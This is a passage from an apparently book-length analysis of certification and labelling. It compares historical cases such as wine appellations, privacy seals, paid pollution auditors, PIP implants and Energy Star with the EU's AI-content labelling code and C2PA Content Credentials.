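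A 1935 law created the *appellation d'origine contrôlée*, or AOC, the model for most later protected food names. An AOC specifies which plots qualify, which grapes a grower may plant, a maximum yield and a minimum alcohol content. The maximum yield was usually 20 to 50 hectolitres a hectare, and the minimum alcohol content was usually 10% to 15%. Officials checked compliance, and a levy of two francs a hectolitre on AOC wine helped to pay for the system. Growers who did not want to follow the rules could sell their wine without the AOC.

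Merel, Ortiz-Bobea and Paroissien (2020), in *How Big is the "Lemons" Problem?*, make the strongest case that these rules worked. They compared wine prices in each department from 1907 to 1969 with the share of its vineyards that qualified for an AOC, as officials created more than 250 AOCs. The average price rose by 42% in a department where all vineyards qualified, compared with one where none did. About 32% of French vineyards qualified by the end of the period, and 32% of 42% is about 13%, so they conclude that buyers' inability to recognise good wine had been costing the market up to 13% of its value.

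A price rise could also mean that the rules had restricted supply, but Merel and colleagues found no fall in production. They also tested and rejected the possibility that the rules had only separated existing good wine from bad. They infer by elimination that growers made better wine. Nobody can now check this by tasting the wines of 1930 beside those of 1950, and some buyers may have paid more just for an official name. The 13% also leaves out what it cost growers to meet the rules.

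Producers received the gains in any case, at least in the economists' simplified model of the market. Stanziani, in *French Collective Wine Branding in Comparative Perspective, Nineteenth-Twentieth Centuries*, calls the 1935 system a formidable tool that protected one group of producers against outsiders and against members tempted to cheat. That is compatible with the price evidence. Growers wanted the controls because each profited from the others' honesty.

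The 1908 law set a regional boundary and brought a clear gain to one small region that already had a strong reputation. The 1935 law set rules about the land, the vines and the yield, enforced by inspectors, and raised prices across France.

### Brunello, or the right place and the wrong grape

Brunello di Montalcino, an expensive Tuscan red wine, must be made entirely from Sangiovese grapes. In spring 2008 a Siena prosecutor, Nino Calabrese, seized 6.5 million litres of it, according to the wine magazine Decanter. He suspected several of the best-known estates of blending in other varieties. WineNews reported that the grapes had grown in Montalcino, so the suspected violation concerned only the grape varieties.

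The Brunello case started with complaints from producers, not with inspectors or a laboratory. According to WineNews, prosecutors acted on those complaints and built the case mainly on documents, which filled 20 archive boxes. In Decanter's *Producers insist on innocence in Brunello affair*, officials said they had found 350 hectares of vineyard planted with unauthorised grapes. A vineyard register can reveal such vines, but not which barrel their grapes went into.

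A government laboratory in Florence tested the seized wine. Red wine gets its colour from pigments that differ between grape varieties, and Sangiovese has very little of one group that is common in Merlot and Cabernet Sauvignon. But the pigments break down over time, and Brunello must age for years before sale, so a small addition of other grapes can be hard to prove. Decanter's *Banfi Brunello released* reported that prosecutors released the 2003 wine of Banfi, one of the largest estates, after a disputed test.

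The authorities downgraded about a fifth of the seized Brunello, some 1.3 million litres, to a lower category with looser rules. They fully cleared two estates, Biondi Santi and Col d'Orcia. The producers' consortium had been responsible for checking its own members, and WineNews reported that the consortium's manager and a former president accepted plea bargains of 16 and 12 months over false official documents.

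The producers then voted on the rule in October 2008, and 96% chose to keep Brunello pure Sangiovese, according to Decanter's *Brunello*. A second dispute, in 2011, concerned Rosso di Montalcino, a cheaper wine from the same vineyards. One proposal would have allowed 15% of other grapes in the basic version. Ezio Rivella, the consortium's president and a former director of Banfi, had argued for allowing other grapes in Brunello. Italian law gave more votes to members who produced more wine, according to Decanter's *Montalcino changes demanded by markets, says consorzio*.

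Small and medium-sized wineries averaged 3 votes each and the biggest had up to 60, according to Decanter's *Montalcino throws out Rosso changes*. Even so, 69% of the votes went against the change. Small producers had a commercial reason to keep the strict rule, since Sangiovese set their wine apart from the many Tuscan blends.

Paper records have weaknesses too. In 2014, after a tip from the consortium, Italian police seized more than 165,000 litres of wine that they believed a consultant had passed off as Brunello and Rosso. They suspected the consultant of hacking into government records, according to Decanter's *Italian police uncover Brunello di Montalcino scam*.

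In the 1970s, three old Tuscan winemaking families gave up the Chianti name to make wines that broke its rules, which then required white grapes in the blend. They had to sell these "Super Tuscans" in a low-ranking category, but buyers paid high prices for them. The definition of a genuine Tuscan wine had fallen behind what good winemakers were doing, and the authorities later changed the rules to fit.

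### When is a picture AI-generated enough?

AI labels raised the same difficulty almost at once. In May 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began labelling pictures "Made with AI" if their files contained standard markers for AI or their uploaders declared its use. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs, including one by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. Editing programs were adding the markers after small repairs, such as removing a speck with an AI tool, and Meta's software treated the markers as signs of an AI picture.

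In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures that people had only edited with AI, and kept it visible for pictures that AI had generated. Photographers' edited pictures no longer carried a visible label that they found insulting. But if a forger uses AI to add a face to a photograph of a real crowd, that label is also in the menu, which most viewers never open.

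Meta's first rule resembled the Champagne line of 1908 because it depended on where a picture had been, in this case inside an AI program, regardless of what had happened to it there. The EU's exemption for minor edits is closer to the law of 1935. According to Pellicano, of the law firm Reed Smith, the exemption depends partly on whether AI has substantially changed the material's meaning.

Judging by meaning is sensible, but it rules out any simple measurement. Suppose a photograph of a demonstration has 24 million pixels. Software that reduces the grain may change nearly all of them without changing the scene. Removing one protester's placard might change only 40,000, a sixth of 1%, and could reverse what the picture seems to show. An assayer can weigh the silver in a spoon, but the proportion of pixels that AI changed is almost no help in deciding whether a picture deserves a label.

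Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, argues that the test is whether AI materially changes what the content communicates. Her hard cases include beauty filters, automatic captions, extended backgrounds and swapped faces. A face swap in a news clip is easy to classify under this test. A beauty filter is harder because the answer can depend on who publishes the content and why. The filter may be harmless in a holiday video but deceptive in an advertisement for skin cream.

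According to Pellicano, the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice, from December 2025, divided content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". "Assisted" could have covered almost anything, including a corrected spelling. The second draft, from March 2026, changed the categories to "generated" and "modified", and the final Code kept them. As Sekwenz reads the second draft, the first icon was for work with no human contribution beyond the prompt, and the second was for existing human work that AI had partly altered.

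If an artist repaints half of an AI-generated picture, neither description fits it well. The draft allowed publishers to use a plain "AI" icon with a written explanation, which is more accurate but takes longer to read. The drafters left the question of when a label is necessary to the European Commission's guidelines.

Private firms largely decide how these words apply to millions of uploads. The provider decides which of its tools count as standard editing, the publisher decides whether a label is due, and the platform may overrule the publisher. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report many of their decisions about users' content to a public database. Sekwenz counted about 153 million reports filed there under "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. In 98% of them, the platform had acted on its own initiative, without a complaint from a user or an official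 body.

About 130 million of the reports concerned removals, 19 million concerned reduced visibility, and only 1.4 million concerned labels. Sekwenz warns that the reports do not prove that platforms acted because the content was synthetic, and that platforms may apply labels they never report. Still, a wrong classification can harm someone far more than an ugly icon can. She cites a study of TikTok's warning labels on COVID-19 videos in which 37.3% of the videos examined were labelled although they were benign.

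### Who had a seat

The people who drew the wine boundaries mostly owned vineyards or sold wine. A wider range of people wrote the rules on AI marks, but the companies that must follow those rules took part at every stage.

| Body | Who took part | Who had little or no say |
|---|---|---|
| Douro Company, 1756 | A president, twelve deputies, a secretary and six experienced wine traders, with leading landowners in charge | Small growers; British merchants, since deputies had to be Portuguese |
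| Champagne commission, 1908 | 28 members from the Marne, 13 from the Aisne, 12 from the Aube | The Aube, which the others could outvote; drinkers |
| National committee for AOC wines, 1935 | Growers' associations and wholesalers, members of parliament, officials | Drinkers |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025–26 | Academic chairs; AI firms, makers of marking and detection tools, associations of deployers, civil society groups, researchers | Ordinary viewers, except through civil society groups |
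| C2PA, from 2021 | Technology and media companies | Governments; most photographers and viewers |

For the Code, the European Commission put out a public call and let eligible applicants join a working group on either providers or deployers. Independent chairs led both groups. Organisations that did not meet the criteria could attend meetings as observers and send written comments. The Commission kept the power to approve the result. No wine body in the table gave a formal place to researchers or to groups that might represent buyers.

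C2PA looks more like the wine bodies. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification firm Truepic founded it in 2021, and Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024. Several of these companies sell the software and devices that write Content Credentials. The coalition decides which words a record can use to describe an edit and keeps the trust list. If IPTC is right that only C2PA's technology meets the EU Code's criteria, a public rule now depends on a standard the industry wrote for itself.

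The comparison with the Douro is limited because Pombal's officials dug up their competitors' vines, whereas anyone may read C2PA's standard and use it without paying a licence fee. Champagne growers wanted a narrow boundary because the name raised their prices, but an AI firm has little reason to keep others from labelling their output. It does have an interest in a broad definition of standard editing, which would exempt more of its own tools from marking.

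People also need a way to challenge a classification they think is wrong. The Aube growers got the boundary moved with the help of the courts, but it took nearly twenty years. A news photographer whose picture carries a false AI label cannot wait that long, because the picture may be worthless by the next day. Sekwenz recommends that platforms tell users which part of an image they identified as AI-made, accept evidence from users about how they took it, and correct mistakes on appeal.

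## Can a certifier be trusted when those it certifies pay it?

Even when people agree on what a mark means, someone has to check who has earned it, and the firm being inspected usually pays for the inspection. Some trades have also checked themselves. The Brunello producers' consortium policed its own members, and the London assay office that let substandard spoons through before 1773 belonged to the goldsmiths' guild.

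A certifier paid by those it certifies may be tempted to skip checks. Suppose one has 100 applicants, 20 of whom fall short of its standard. It charges each successful applicant $1,000 a year, and a proper check costs it $300. If it checks everybody and rejects the 20, it collects $80,000 in fees, spends $30,000 and keeps $50,000. If it checks nobody and accepts everybody, it keeps $100,000. The extra $50,000 comes to $2,500 for each bad applicant. If outsiders discover one bad certificate in ten, checking everybody is more profitable only when each discovery costs the certifier more than $25,000 in fines, damages or lost business.

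Applicants quickly learn which certifier is easiest to satisfy, but buyers of credence goods are slow to find out that a certifier has become careless. The risk to its reputation may therefore not be enough to keep a certifier strict when applicants pay it.

### A seal for websites

In the late 1990s a group of companies set up TRUSTe, which licensed a privacy seal to websites for a yearly fee that later reached $7,999 for the largest sites. According to *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), the founders preferred a private seal to the regulation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules.

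Edelman tested whether sites with the seal were safer. He took about half a million of the most visited websites and used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on a test machine and looked for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of the other sites.

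A mark is informative only if good sellers are more likely to have it than bad ones. In Edelman's data, the TRUSTe seal appeared on about 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy sites and 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups.

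TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. It also reasonably objected that the seal's rules concerned privacy and did not restrict junk mail or spyware, so a site could fail Edelman's test without breaking them. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that ordinary visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

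According to its own records, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its terms forbade visitors to rely on its certifications. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* attributes this leniency to the fee, since a certifier is paid for each certificate it issues but not for rejecting an applicant.

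If the seal was worthless, visitors should have learned to ignore it and sites should have stopped paying. Edelman suggests that respectable companies joined first and gave the seal a good name, from which later members profited. None of the 28 sites that held the seal in January 1998 failed his test, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006. The trend is approximate because he had to judge the earlier members by their later conduct.

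Competition did not reward a stricter rival seal, the Better Business Bureau's BBBOnLine Privacy. It had about three dozen rules, and its staff examined applicants in detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites in Edelman's sample failed, though a random group of 287 sites would do as well about one time in 14. The careful checks created a backlog, and the bureau had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

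The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised to review its members every year but skipped more than 1,000 reviews between 2006 and January 2013, and that it had let members keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a business in 2008. TRUSTe settled in November 2014 without admitting wrongdoing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014), TRUSTe's chief executive said that the missed reviews were under 10% of the total and that most of the members concerned had two-year contracts and were reviewed on renewal.

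TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC's (2015) final order also required it to stop misrepresenting its checks and to keep detailed records of its work on children's privacy for ten years. The order still allowed TRUSTe to charge its members for the seal. A fine of that size, years later, would hardly have changed the invented certifier's calculation.

### Changing who pays the auditor

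The best evidence that payment matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential needed a yearly report from a private auditor, whom they chose and paid. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm had to leave a plant after three years, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

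Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
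- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The less accurate half of the auditors got 35,000 or 40,000 rupees an audit and the more accurate half got 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end, the engineers secretly repeated readings at a sample of those plants too. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the plants' own auditors had reported 93% of readings within the legal limit, and 73% in a narrow band just below it. When the engineers measured, 19% fell in that band and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

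Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution at the plants that were not paying them, so it is unlikely that the new system had merely attracted more honest firms. The new system also modestly reduced pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

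Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements, and a higher fee does little if nobody repeats the measurements, because the plant can still bribe the auditor. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Its auditors put 39% of particulate readings in the suspicious band, while the engineers found 14% there.

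Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and brought them into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported this one. The experiment covered one industry regulator in one state, and auditors elsewhere may already be more honest. But it shows that professional rules alone can't be relied on to keep auditors honest, since Gujarat already had those rules.

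### The implants with a certificate

A certifier can also fail by checking only what it is required to check. In the EU, a manufacturer puts the letters CE on a product to declare that it meets European rules. For risky medical devices, the manufacturer must first get a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation approved by a national government. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it.

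The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland to audit its breast implant production. PIP filled many implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). TÜV Rheinland audited the factory's quality system but did not test the finished implants. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its founder later admitted that staff had hidden the evidence.

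According to *Comparison of the Explantation Rate of Poly Implant Prothèse, Allergan, and Pérouse*, a study from one surgical centre, the fraud came to light when an abnormal number of ruptures led to more frequent factory inspections, which found the wrong silicone. A woman could not have discovered this herself unless an implant failed, and the mark on the packaging was supposed to make up for her inability to check.

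Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received the implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 because PIP had become insolvent. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that the company was not using approved silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if evidence suggested that a device broke the rules. The court agreed that their role was to protect patients, but left the conditions for their liability to national law.

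French courts disagreed. A court in Toulon found against TÜV Rheinland in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in July 2015 and dismissed claims by foreign distributors and more than 3,000 other people (Yeo, *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector*, 2015). France's highest court reopened the matter in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent, although TÜV Rheinland stresses in *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) that the court dismissed many of the plaintiffs' claims.

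PIP set out to deceive its certifier, so the case is weaker evidence of capture than Gujarat. But a certifier that wanted to keep its client had no reason to look harder than the rules required, and they required little. Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, notes that the scandal heavily influenced the EU's revision of its device rules. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, but the firms they certify still pay them.

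### An alarm clock that runs on petrol

Certifiers can fail even when they don't depend on fees. Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, belongs to two government departments that had no fee income from it. In 2009 and 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, invented four manufacturers and applied for the label on 20 invented products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme approved 15 of them, rejected two and did not answer about the other three.

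Energy Star approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes, and it accepted a heat pump with a claimed efficiency higher than that of any product on its list. Real companies then asked to buy products from two of the invented firms because those firms were listed as Energy Star partners.

Energy Star largely took manufacturers' figures on trust and required independent verification for only four of GAO's 20 fake products. It stopped two of those four, both of which had to be verified by a specific firm it had chosen. Another got through because GAO itself certified that the product met an ozone safety standard. Officials replied that tests on products already in shops and complaints from competitors kept the label reliable. GAO did not examine those later checks, so its result shows only how easily a product could get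 the label. From 2011 Energy Star required laboratory tests and approval by an outside certifier before a product could use the label.

TRUSTe had a financial reason not to check the applicants that paid it, but Energy Star also failed to check, without that incentive. Ending payment by applicants therefore helps only if someone also tests what is being certified.

### Two certifiers with better records

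Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has tested electrical goods in the United States since 1894, and manufacturers pay for the tests. Its founder, William Henry Merrill, was an electrical engineer who worked for fire insurers. If UL approved a lamp that started fires, the insurers backing UL paid for the damage. Parliament imposed a similar liability on the London goldsmiths in 1478, but the insurers took theirs on for their own reasons.

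UL's customers also have less freedom to choose a lenient tester, because building inspectors, insurers and large retailers look for a safety mark from a laboratory they trust. UL's inspectors visit factories without warning, usually several times a year, to compare current products with the approved sample.

UL's record is good but not perfect. In 1998 the manufacturer of Omega fire sprinklers, which UL had listed, had to replace about eight million of them. The original arrangement, in which insurers funded UL, has also weakened, because UL has long relied on manufacturers' fees and its testing business became a for-profit company in 2012. It now competes with other federally recognized laboratories. UL's record is therefore partly evidence of how certification worked when insurers funded it a century ago.

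Kosher certification faces the same conflict of interest in a purer form. Food companies pay rabbis or agencies to confirm that their products follow Jewish dietary law, and shoppers cannot tell by eating a biscuit whether its fat came from a pig. In the early twentieth century, American kosher meat was notorious for fraud. In *Kosher* (2013), the American law professor Timothy Lytton describes how a few large agencies, the largest of which is the Orthodox Union, built a system that shoppers trust.

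Lytton attributes this partly to the agencies' dependence on one another. A kosher biscuit may contain flavouring certified by one agency and an emulsifier certified by another. If the emulsifier turns out not to be kosher, neither is the biscuit, and the agency that approved the biscuit loses credibility with its own customers. Agencies therefore have a strong reason to examine each other's standards and refuse ingredients from a lax certifier. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors competed for the same plants and did not rely on one another's reports, so competition pushed standards down.

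Observant buyers provide much of the remaining check on kosher certifiers. They are a minority of the people who buy kosher food, but they care enough to follow reports of errors, ask questions and abandon an agency. Many certifiers share their faith, which gives them a motive beyond the fee.

Fraud is still possible. In 2006 shoppers in Monsey, New York, learned that a trusted butcher supervised by a local rabbi had sold ordinary chicken as kosher. Lytton's evidence comes from history and interviews, without follow-up measurements like those the engineers took in Gujarat, so it is better for showing how the system works than how often it fails.

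### Taking away a certifier's licence

Websites, like signers of Content Credentials, buy their security certificates from certificate authorities. But browser makers such as Google, Mozilla and Microsoft decide which authorities their software accepts, and in 2011 they stopped accepting DigiNotar, a Dutch authority.

That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar's systems and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. In July DigiNotar discovered the break-in but told neither the browser makers nor the public. The break-in became public in late August, when an Iranian user asked about a warning from Google's browser. Within days the main browser makers had stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

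DigiNotar lost far more than the $25,000 in the invented example. The people who imposed that loss did not depend on its fees and had a direct interest in their own users' safety. But the punishment also hurt honest customers, including the Dutch government, which had to replace the DigiNotar certificates on its websites in a hurry.

Large certifiers are harder to punish because a ban also harms the websites that rely on them. When Google lost confidence in Symantec's certificates in 2017, it phased them out over more than a year, because a sudden ban would have broken many websites. DigiNotar was small enough for browsers to drop within a week.

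### Who vouches for Content Credentials?

A provider that watermarks its pictures tests its own mark, so it has no certifier to influence. It would also choose any outside experts it invited under the EU's Code of Practice. Indicator and WITNESS's test of thirteen companies' detectors worked rather like the repeat visits in Gujarat, although no regulator had ordered it.

Content Credentials have a certifier. According to slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a sister project in the Linux Foundation, C2PA writes the rules and publishes a list of approved products alongside the trust list of certificate authorities.

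C2PA is a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts industry standards. It depends on funding from its corporate members, several of which make products that sign files. Its specification has provided for an official trust list since January 2024, but C2PA (2025) acknowledges that the list was internal and unofficial until recently. The conformance programme, which now manages the list, opened in June 2025, and any certificate authority that meets C2PA's policy can join.

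A company that wants approval for a camera or an editing program signs a legal agreement with C2PA, supplies diagrams and documentation, and answers questions from the programme's staff, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. (The initiative is an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard.) If the staff accept the product, it goes on the public list, and the company can get a signing certificate from an authority on the trust list. One such authority, SSL.com, publishes a guide for potential customers, *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*.

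This division of labour is a safeguard. An authority that sells certificates benefits when applicants pass, but C2PA decides who passes, and an applicant cannot get onto the same list through an easier programme. The remaining weakness is that C2PA's staff may have to judge a product from one of the companies that fund C2PA.

The C2PA conformance programme also judges products mostly on paper. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) records that in the first phase applicants themselves declare that they meet the specification and the security requirements. The organisers said this was because auditing is complex and they wanted to launch quickly. Applicants can seek either of two levels of assurance, and the higher one requires more security. Golaszewski and colleagues found in April 2026 that certifiers still did not examine a product's source code or how it worked, and that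 the programme set no security requirements for validators, the products viewers depend on to detect a forgery. They want independent security audits.

C2PA describes itself more confidently, saying that approved products meet "stringent technical and security requirements" and are vetted by an Administering Authority it appointed. Both accounts can be true, since the requirements may be strict even though applicants supply the evidence that they meet them. Energy Star's requirements were also clear enough, yet the petrol alarm clock met them on paper.

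The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme with Bluetooth and Wi-Fi certification. The comparison works for compatibility, but not for faults that users can't see. A headset that doesn't follow the Bluetooth standard won't connect, so its owner finds out and returns it. But if a camera signs pictures it did not take, the files still open and display normally, so its owner has no reason to return it until an expert tries to trick it, as Nikon's case showed.

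When a signer turns out to be unreliable, the certificate authority can revoke its certificate. C2PA can also remove the signer's product from its product list, which should stop the product from getting new certificates, or remove the authority from the trust list. Revocation is the most precise remedy, but validators don't have to check for it. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, approved validators must consult the trust list, so removing an authority would have the widest effect. It would also stop validators from trusting the authority's honest customers, as happened with DigiNotar.

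The browser makers had another advantage over C2PA, since DigiNotar did not sit on the committees that decided in 2011 whether to keep trusting it. The companies with most influence over C2PA's trust list include some of the largest signers. Because the standard is open, a platform or newspaper could keep its own list and refuse a signer that C2PA still accepts. That would give signers a stronger reason to behave well, but two validators would disagree about the same file more often.

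The table compares the safeguards from these cases with those that exist for AI marks. The Content Credentials column is based on Golaszewski and colleagues' account of the programme and on C2PA's own documents.

| Safeguard | Where it helped | Content Credentials | Providers' watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm under inspection does not choose the checker | Gujarat; Energy Star's two rejections | Yes, but the firm may help to fund the checker | No, the provider tests its own mark |
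| A second party repeats the check | Gujarat | Not required | Authorities may review results; journalists have run tests |
| Surprise visits or tests of products on sale | Underwriters Laboratories | Not required for approval | Anyone can test the public tools |
| The certifier loses money over a bad certificate | Insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories | Mainly a loss of reputation | No certifier; the provider risks a fine |
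| Certifiers depend on one another's work | Kosher agencies | Partly, since one bad signer harms trust in the shared list | Partly, where firms share a watermark |
| Independent bodies can withdraw recognition | Browser makers and DigiNotar | Possible, since anyone may build a validator with its own list | No equivalent |
| Expert users look for faults | Kosher shoppers; building inspectors | Yes, mostly outside researchers | Yes, where detectors are public |

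Repeat testing would be the simplest of the missing safeguards to add. C2PA could buy approved cameras and programs as an ordinary customer would, and have an outside laboratory try to make them sign false records. The Gujarat results suggest that C2PA need not test every product, since repeating a fifth of the readings was enough when auditors did not know which fifth would be repeated. The laboratory's fee would have to come from a common fund, and someone other than the product's maker would have to choose the laboratory.

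## What happens when a mark makes goods worth less?

Websites paid TRUSTe for its seal, and camera makers apply for a place on C2PA's list, because the mark helps them. But many publishers would rather leave off a label saying that AI made their content. Governments have imposed unwelcome marks before, on foreign knives, margarine and genetically modified (GM) food, and sellers worked hard to avoid them. Some of these marks later changed meaning, and one became a sign of quality.

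### Why silence can count as bad news

Suppose five sellers each have a jar of honey. The jars look alike but are worth £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5, and every seller can prove a jar's worth for free. If nobody does, buyers pay the average, £3, so the owners of the £4 and £5 jars gain by showing proof. The jars without proof are now worth £2 on average, so the owner of the £3 jar shows proof too. That lowers the average to £1.50, and the owner of the £2 jar follows. Only the owner of the £1 jar shows no proof, so buyers know that a jar without proof is worth £1.

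The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out this reasoning in separate 1981 papers. If it always held, governments would never need to order sellers to label bad goods.

Voluntary disclosure can fail because proof costs money. If it costs £1.10 a jar, the owners of the two best jars still pay. The owner of the £3 jar would keep only £1.90, and does better by selling without proof for £2. Decent honey then sells at a discount because buyers cannot tell it from the bad. Buyers must also believe that the seller knows the quality and could prove it before they take silence as a sign of poor honey, since a shopkeeper may be silent out of ignorance.

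Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game in which one player knew a number and could show or hide it but not lie about it. Players with low numbers often hid them and gained by doing so, because the other players guessed too high.

The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in New York supermarkets. Before 1994, makers could choose whether to print a nutrition panel. Nearly all the low-fat dressings had one and many fattier ones did not, much as the theory predicts. But when panels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share, so some shoppers had evidently not taken the missing panel as a warning.

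The absence of an AI label is even harder to interpret. A photographer who used no AI usually cannot prove it easily, so photographs made without AI and undisclosed AI images both circulate without a mark. That is a good argument for compulsory AI labels, but a compulsory label also gives sellers who dislike it a reason to look for ways to avoid it.

### "Made in Germany"

In the 1880s the cutlers of Sheffield complained that makers in Solingen, a German town known for its blades, were selling cheap knives stamped with Sheffield's name or the marks of Sheffield firms. The Cutlers' Company, the local guild, lobbied for a law, and Parliament passed the Merchandise Marks Act in August 1887. The Act required foreign goods with a British maker's name or mark to state clearly which country they came from.

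The words "Made in Germany" were meant to discourage buyers. Franz Reuleaux, Germany's commissioner at the 1876 Philadelphia exhibition, had called his country's exhibits cheap and bad.

The act did not require a mark on every import, so a German maker could avoid the words by shipping plain goods without any English name. Makers who did use the words benefited unexpectedly. Parliamentary committees heard in the 1890s that overseas customers of British merchants were learning from the mark where the goods came from and ordering directly from Germany.

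In 1896 the journalist Ernest Williams published *Made in Germany*, a book that urged Britain to protect its industries. Williams warned readers that they would find those words on their toys, pencils and much else at home. The book sold well, but it also showed the public how many German goods people were happily buying.

German exports roughly tripled between 1887 and 1913. The label explains little of that growth, because German firms had improved their products and led the world in new industries such as synthetic dyes. But someone whose marked knife stayed sharp could look for the same words next time, so the mark worked like one of Akerlof's brand names. German firms came to use it by choice, and German courts now protect it. In 2011 a court in Düsseldorf objected to advertising a cutlery set as German when part of it came from China.

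A mark can recover in this way only if buyers can judge the goods for themselves, as they can judge whether a knife cuts. People can judge whether an AI-made illustration is attractive or an AI-made game is fun, but they cannot tell by looking whether a news picture shows something that happened.

### Butter's rival

Parliament passed the Margarine Act in the same month as the Merchandise Marks Act. The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès had invented margarine in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter, and British shops were selling it as "butterine". Farmers and butter traders complained that shopkeepers also passed it off as butter. The act made sellers mark it "Margarine" in capital letters, so they could no longer use the more appealing name.

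American dairy farmers won much harsher rules against margarine. In 1886 Congress taxed it at 2 cents a pound and imposed licence fees on everyone who made or sold it. From 1902 the tax was 10 cents a pound on artificially coloured yellow margarine and a quarter of a cent on white. Several states ordered makers to dye it pink, until the Supreme Court struck down New Hampshire's version in 1898. Dairies were allowed to colour their pale winter butter.

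A maker who left out the dye saved 9¾ cents a pound in tax, so manufacturers sold white margarine with a separate packet of colouring, which families kneaded in at home. Others tried naturally yellow ingredients, such as palm oil. Congress ended that saving in 1931 by taxing yellow margarine whatever the source of its colour.

By then cotton and soya farmers were supplying the oil for margarine, and they became a political rival to the dairy lobby. Congress repealed the tax in 1950, and by the end of the decade Americans ate more margarine than butter. Wisconsin, a dairy state, banned yellow margarine until 1967. Meanwhile, the name "margarine" had come to suggest health because doctors were recommending vegetable fats, but it lost that association when research in the 1990s linked the trans fats in many margarines to heart disease.

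The fraud was real, and a plain name on the packet was a sensible answer. But the colour tax mostly punished buyers who knew they were getting margarine and wanted it yellow. It's worth asking whether an AI labelling rule only informs the audience or also makes the content unpleasant to use, especially when human competitors have asked for the rule.

### Genetically modified food

A GM label does not always deter buyers. From 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, sold tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million of them. From the autumn of 1998, after the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, public opinion changed and sales fell sharply, although the wording on the tin stayed the same. The shops withdrew the purée in 1999.

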